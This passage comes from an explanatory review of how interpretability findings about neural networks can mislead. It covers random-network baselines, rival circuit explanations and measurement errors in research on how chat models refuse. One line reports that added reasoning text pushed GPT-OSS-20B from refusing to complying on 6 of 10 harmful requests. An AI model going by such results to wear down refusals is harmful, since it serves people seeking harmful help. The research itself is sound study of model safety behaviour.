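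With 500 sentences, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better on parts of speech than copies with random weights. The words themselves carry much of this information, since "the" is nearly always an article, and it survives a pass through random layers. The probe's accuracy is real on every layer, and the comparison measures how much training adds to it.

For the third task, the researchers trained a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. They randomised the transformer layers but kept the trained vectors for the input words. Those vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, with a gap of about 25 standard deviations by the end of the network. A researcher who compared the probe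 only with guessing would credit the layers with geographic information that was mostly present in the input vectors.

The choice of random copy therefore affects the conclusion. If the researchers had also randomised the word vectors, the test would have measured what the whole network learned rather than what its layers added. The paper also lists controls that need less compute, such as re-randomising a single block, rotating the activations at random or shuffling the labels, several of which take at most one run of the network.

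The paper rightly calls the test "a low bar". It can rule out explanations that a random network would also produce, but a trained network may support several incompatible explanations that all beat every random copy.

### When several explanations fit equally well

Explanations can fail to be unique in two ways, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. *Underspecification* mainly affects methods that predict, such as probes and dictionaries, because many models can fit the same data. Researchers can reduce it by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, for example by limiting a probe's size. *Overdetermination* mainly affects methods that intervene, and arises when a network has several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone. Restricting the explanations doesn't help much with overdetermination, so researchers need additional interventions.

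The paper gives a small example of overdetermination. A network receives X, which is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either component is 1, so it always equals X. If a researcher isolates a circuit by setting everything outside it to 0, the circuit containing only A reproduces the network's output perfectly, and so does the circuit containing only B. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle which to choose. Neither does any other preference that treats A and B alike, because swapping the two components leaves the network unchanged.

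| Experiment | Network | Circuit with A | Circuit with B | Circuit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0, nothing changed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1, nothing changed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two experiments rule out all but one explanation. As long as some explanation fits exactly, adding experiments can reduce the number that fit but never increase it. Here the researchers knew which components to change, but in a large network a backup component may switch on only in certain contexts, and finding the experiments that expose it is an unsolved problem.

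Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the rival explanations in networks small enough to search completely in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways. A network could, for instance, check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is.

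Méloux and colleagues listed the possible circuits in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and found 85 that still computed XOR without error when everything outside the circuit was removed. They then looked for logic gates that matched the activations of each neuron in a circuit, and found an average of 535.8 valid readings per perfect circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps when activations were swapped between inputs. This gave another 159 matches with 100% interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm, so interventions alone didn't identify a single explanation.

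Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches with an algorithm from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, possibly because they had less spare capacity.

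These totals are easy to overinterpret. A perfect circuit may stay perfect when it gains a connection that does little, so some of the 85 probably differ only slightly. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in a different set of neurons as a competing explanation, a distinction that matters more for editing the network than for understanding what it computes. Their search removes the parts outside the circuit entirely, and Geng and colleagues found that faithfulness scores were least reliable when they replaced those parts with zeros. However, the search missed some explanations that would have qualified, because it skipped cases in which several neurons jointly represent a gate and, in the larger experiments, the densest circuits.

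It is also uncertain whether these results extend to real models. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, which have three neurons each. They couldn't search the rest of the network. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209, and otherwise it has none. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in language models should explain why. That seems fair, but their evidence still comes from toy networks. Their paper and the dead-salmon paper also came from the same French research unit under a shared grant, so they are not independent support for the idea that non-identifiability is the root cause.

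An explanation may not have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Two circuits that agree on every input and every intervention might be just as harmless. Problems arise when the circuits agree only on the cases already tested, and someone relies on one of them to predict a new case or to decide which component to disable.

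### Two other ways of sorting the failures

Joshi and colleagues use *rung mismatch* for the gap they counted between a claim's wording and the level of its evidence. They also describe an *identification gap*, in which the evidence is of the right kind but fits several answers. Their example is two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method can recover only their mixture.

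This scheme also covers some claims that seem modest. A researcher may find one direction that predicts a concept, although the network represents the concept with several dimensions. Probes trained on different datasets can then find different directions, each a correct but incomplete picture of the same representation. Under the five sources, this would look like a data problem, since changing the dataset changes the direction. Joshi and colleagues instead attribute it to the inference that a direction for the concept is the only one.

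*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) lists six measurement failures from a research programme on how chat models decide to refuse requests and how they represent moral content. Each faulty measurement returned a plausible number and no error message.

| What the number suggested | What was wrong | Nearest of the five sources |
|---|---|---|
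| At one token in OLMo-3, refusal has nothing to do with moral content | Known moral directions scored 0.40 to 0.47 on the same test, below the 0.557 that random directions could reach | Metric |
| One dimension with 32% of the variance distorts every measurement on Llama 3.1 | The outlier affects the tokens of the request, and not the token where the model decides | Data |
| Directions in Qwen 2.5 are no different from random ones | One dimension held 59% of the variance, so random directions scored up to 0.92 | Metric |
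| The components of OLMo-3 write three times as much along the refusal direction as the network contains | The sum left out a normalisation step that this model applies to each block's output | Stand-in model |
| Extra reasoning text can push GPT-OSS-20B towards refusing but never away from it | The harmful requests already met with refusal nearly every time, and the text was too weak to change that | Data |
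| Llama's refusal decision moves easily in one direction only, unlike OLMo's | The patch came at layer 16, after Llama had decided | Intervention |

Each failure had a specific remedy. Including the normalisation step in OLMo-3 reduced the sum from 3.05 to 0.9999 times the true value. With stronger reasoning text, GPT-OSS-20B went from refusing to complying on 6 of 10 harmful requests. At layer 12, the difference between Llama and OLMo fell from 1.03 to 0.26. The evidence comes from one research programme, and each failure appeared in only one or two of its four models. The list contains only the failures that Reblitz-Richardson caught, so the number that went unnoticed is unknown.

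### Three cases under four schemes

The schemes are easiest to compare when applied to the same three cases. The first is a patch that halved GPT-2 small's preference for the right name through a layer 8 MLP that the network doesn't use for this task. The second is BERT's information about where phrases start, which a probe can read but which BERT apparently doesn't need when the word isn't masked. The third is head 10 in layer 11 of GPT-2 small, which lowers the model's preference for the right name but didn't show up when Zhang and Nanda measured probabilities.

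| Scheme | Patch through the layer 8 MLP | Phrase starts in BERT | Head 10 in layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sources | Intervention, or the fitted direction according to Wu and colleagues | Human inference | Metric |
| Four failure modes | Non-identifiability, through overdetermination | Mismatch between measure and claim | Mismatch between measure and claim |
| Evidence against claim | Patching evidence for a claim about the mechanism | Correlation for a claim about use | No gap |
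| Six instrument failures | Not listed | Not listed | Outcome near its limit |

Only the classification of subspace patching as overdetermination comes directly from its source. The other entries are based on each scheme's definitions, and someone else might classify a few differently.

The schemes agree most about BERT. In three of them, the mistake is to infer that the network uses information because a probe can read it, and the remedy is to weaken the claim or run another experiment.

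Explanations of these illusions differ most over the result of patching part of an MLP in GPT-2 small. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats it as overdetermination, which suggests that the model has two pathways that can each do the task alone. That describes backup heads well but fits the MLP poorly, because the patch created the second pathway rather than revealing an existing one. The paper's remedy of running extra experiments still works, since patching the whole MLP exposed the problem. But calling the result overdetermination could mislead someone who wants to know how GPT-2 small normally solves the task.

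Under Joshi and colleagues' scheme, the same patch looks like a wording problem. A researcher could truthfully report that changing this direction shifts the answer without telling the reader that the effect runs through an unused part of the network. Matching claims to evidence prevents overstatement, but it doesn't identify which experiment to run next.

Head 10 shows another limit of that scheme. A researcher who writes "restoring this head doesn't change the probability of the right name" has interventional evidence for an interventional claim, but the head still matters. The probability was already too low to fall much further. Reblitz-Richardson's list handles this case best, because it includes outcomes with little room left to change, and its remedy is to choose inputs on which the outcome can still change. The list has no entry for the other two cases, although the paper warns elsewhere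 that variance isn't causal relevance.

Non-identifiability is therefore plausibly a shared cause in work on circuits, alignments and dictionaries, where researchers have repeatedly found several answers that score the same. It explains the other cases poorly. The true contribution of OLMo-3's components had one right value, and the calculation got it wrong. Before their survey with rearranged labels, Kaur and colleagues watched eleven data scientists look at accurate charts of a model trained on altered data, and most of the eleven missed the oddities or explained them away. A looser description covers more of the table. In most cases, the researcher showed that an explanation fitted the evidence but didn't check what else would have fitted it, such as a random network, a second collection of sentences or a different circuit. Even this doesn't cover head 10, where the researcher would have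 failed to see an effect.

### Whether better methods would be enough

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the fixes so far, such as smaller probes, cross-validation and random baselines, are ordinary statistical remedies that researchers rediscover one method at a time. Some researchers would instead say that each failure belongs to a particular method, and that better methods will remove it. The paper's argument is persuasive for probes, since control tasks and random-network tests rest on nearly the same idea. It is less persuasive for errors like the missing normalisation step, where the fix was a correct formula and involved no statistics.

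Better methods can't help when the evidence doesn't distinguish between the candidate explanations. If the only data are ordinary runs, no improvement in circuit search will let us choose between A and B. Some researchers propose breaking ties by simplicity and other virtues of good explanations. Scientists commonly use these criteria, and they do narrow the field, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that anyone should reject a quite different explanation because it contains one extra node. In their experiments, sparsity didn't single out one explanation.

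Another reply is that interpretability is no worse than other sciences. This may well be right, but nobody has the error rates to confirm it. Psychology had its replication crisis, and brain imaging has produced spurious results such as apparent activity in a dead salmon. Lin and Liu point to econometrics, which never settled its disputes about identification but made it normal for papers to state their assumptions so that others could challenge them. Reblitz-Richardson describes an earlier paper from the same programme, which reported that a model's late layers were 7 to 15 times as fragile as its early ones. A fresh review after publication found that most of the difference came from the scale of the activations, and that the ratio was about 2 once they were normalised. Repeated readings during the work had missed this.

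Interpretability researchers can run checks that researchers in these other sciences can't. Neuroscientists can't scan a brain that has the same anatomy but no experience. An interpretability researcher can randomise a copy of the network, change any activation in it and repeat the whole analysis without retraining. If published claims about networks are no more reliable than early claims about brains, the effort needed to check them is a weak excuse.
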